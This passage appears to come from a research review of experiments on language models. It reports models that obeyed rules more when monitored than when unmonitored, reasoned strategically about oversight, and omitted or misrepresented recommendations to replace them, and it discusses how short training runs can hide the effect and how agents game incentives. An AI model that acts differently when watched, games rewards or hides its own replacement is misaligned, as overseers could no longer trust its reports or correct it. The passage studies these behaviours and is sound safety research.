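The experiment tests part of this path. The researchers switched monitoring on and off while keeping the tasks the same, so the change in conduct must be a response to monitoring. They also trained a control model that had learned about oversight but not the other traits. After the same reinforcement learning, the control behaved almost the same with and without monitoring in two of the tasks. In sales the difference averaged about 0.2, which the researchers attribute mainly to rule-following that hadn't yet spread fully to unmonitored episodes. The implanted traits seem to matter,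 but the control also received much less preparatory training, which could explain some of the gap.

The evidence that continued operation is the link is weaker and rests mostly on the model's written reasoning. An automated classifier found strategic reasoning about oversight in 92–100% of monitored episodes after training, up from 2–26% before, but the researchers haven't yet checked the classifier against human judgements. The behaviour also didn't carry over to a separate benchmark, in which an agent has to summarise a recommendation to replace it. The model omitted or misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in 4.5–11% afterwards.

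The experiment also illustrates how training length can affect what an evaluator sees. The researchers stopped each run when obedience under monitoring levelled off, as a developer might. One of the four programming runs met this condition after four steps, when the difference was 0.02. When they let it continue, the difference reached about 0.5 by step 18. In some other runs the difference peaked and then shrank, so longer training might eventually have produced obedience whether or not anyone was watching.

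Other base models gave mixed results on the sales task. Three of four runs with Qwen3.8-27B reached differences of at least 0.96, while a larger Qwen model stayed at about its starting level and the Nemotron models didn't reproduce the effect. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can amplify the behaviour without rewarding it, but it doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce those traits together.

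### Measuring the effect of an installed incentive

Developers could also add an incentive to a finished system and measure how much its behaviour changes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes this for personal AI agents that keep a memory and an identity over many tasks. The owner would give an agent more computing time, memory or authority when checks confirm that it has done good work, much as an employer uses pay and promotion. The proposed measures include a gaming rate and incentive elasticity, which is how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to the incentive. If a reward plays no part in the agent's decisions, its elasticity is zero.

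Su tested two language models on 60 tasks, with 240 runs in all. Persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

A real incentive would follow a causal path from verified work to future resources to later success, and the agent would work better now because of what it stands to gain. Extra computing resources are a simpler explanation for the improvement on the hard tasks, since they can help a model solve a problem whether or not it responds to incentives. Su separates this allocation effect from the effects of verification and of continuing the relationship, and studies the wider mechanism in a simulation. The gaming rate in the simulation fell from 0.333 to 0.115, but the simulated agent was programmed to respond to incentives.

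An experimenter could test the incentive on real models by giving two groups of agents the same resources for the present task and making future resources depend on verified results for only one group. Any difference in their present work would then reflect a response to the incentive. Højmark and colleagues' 78-point difference is a measurement of this general kind, although the incentive they studied arose unintentionally from the model's training.
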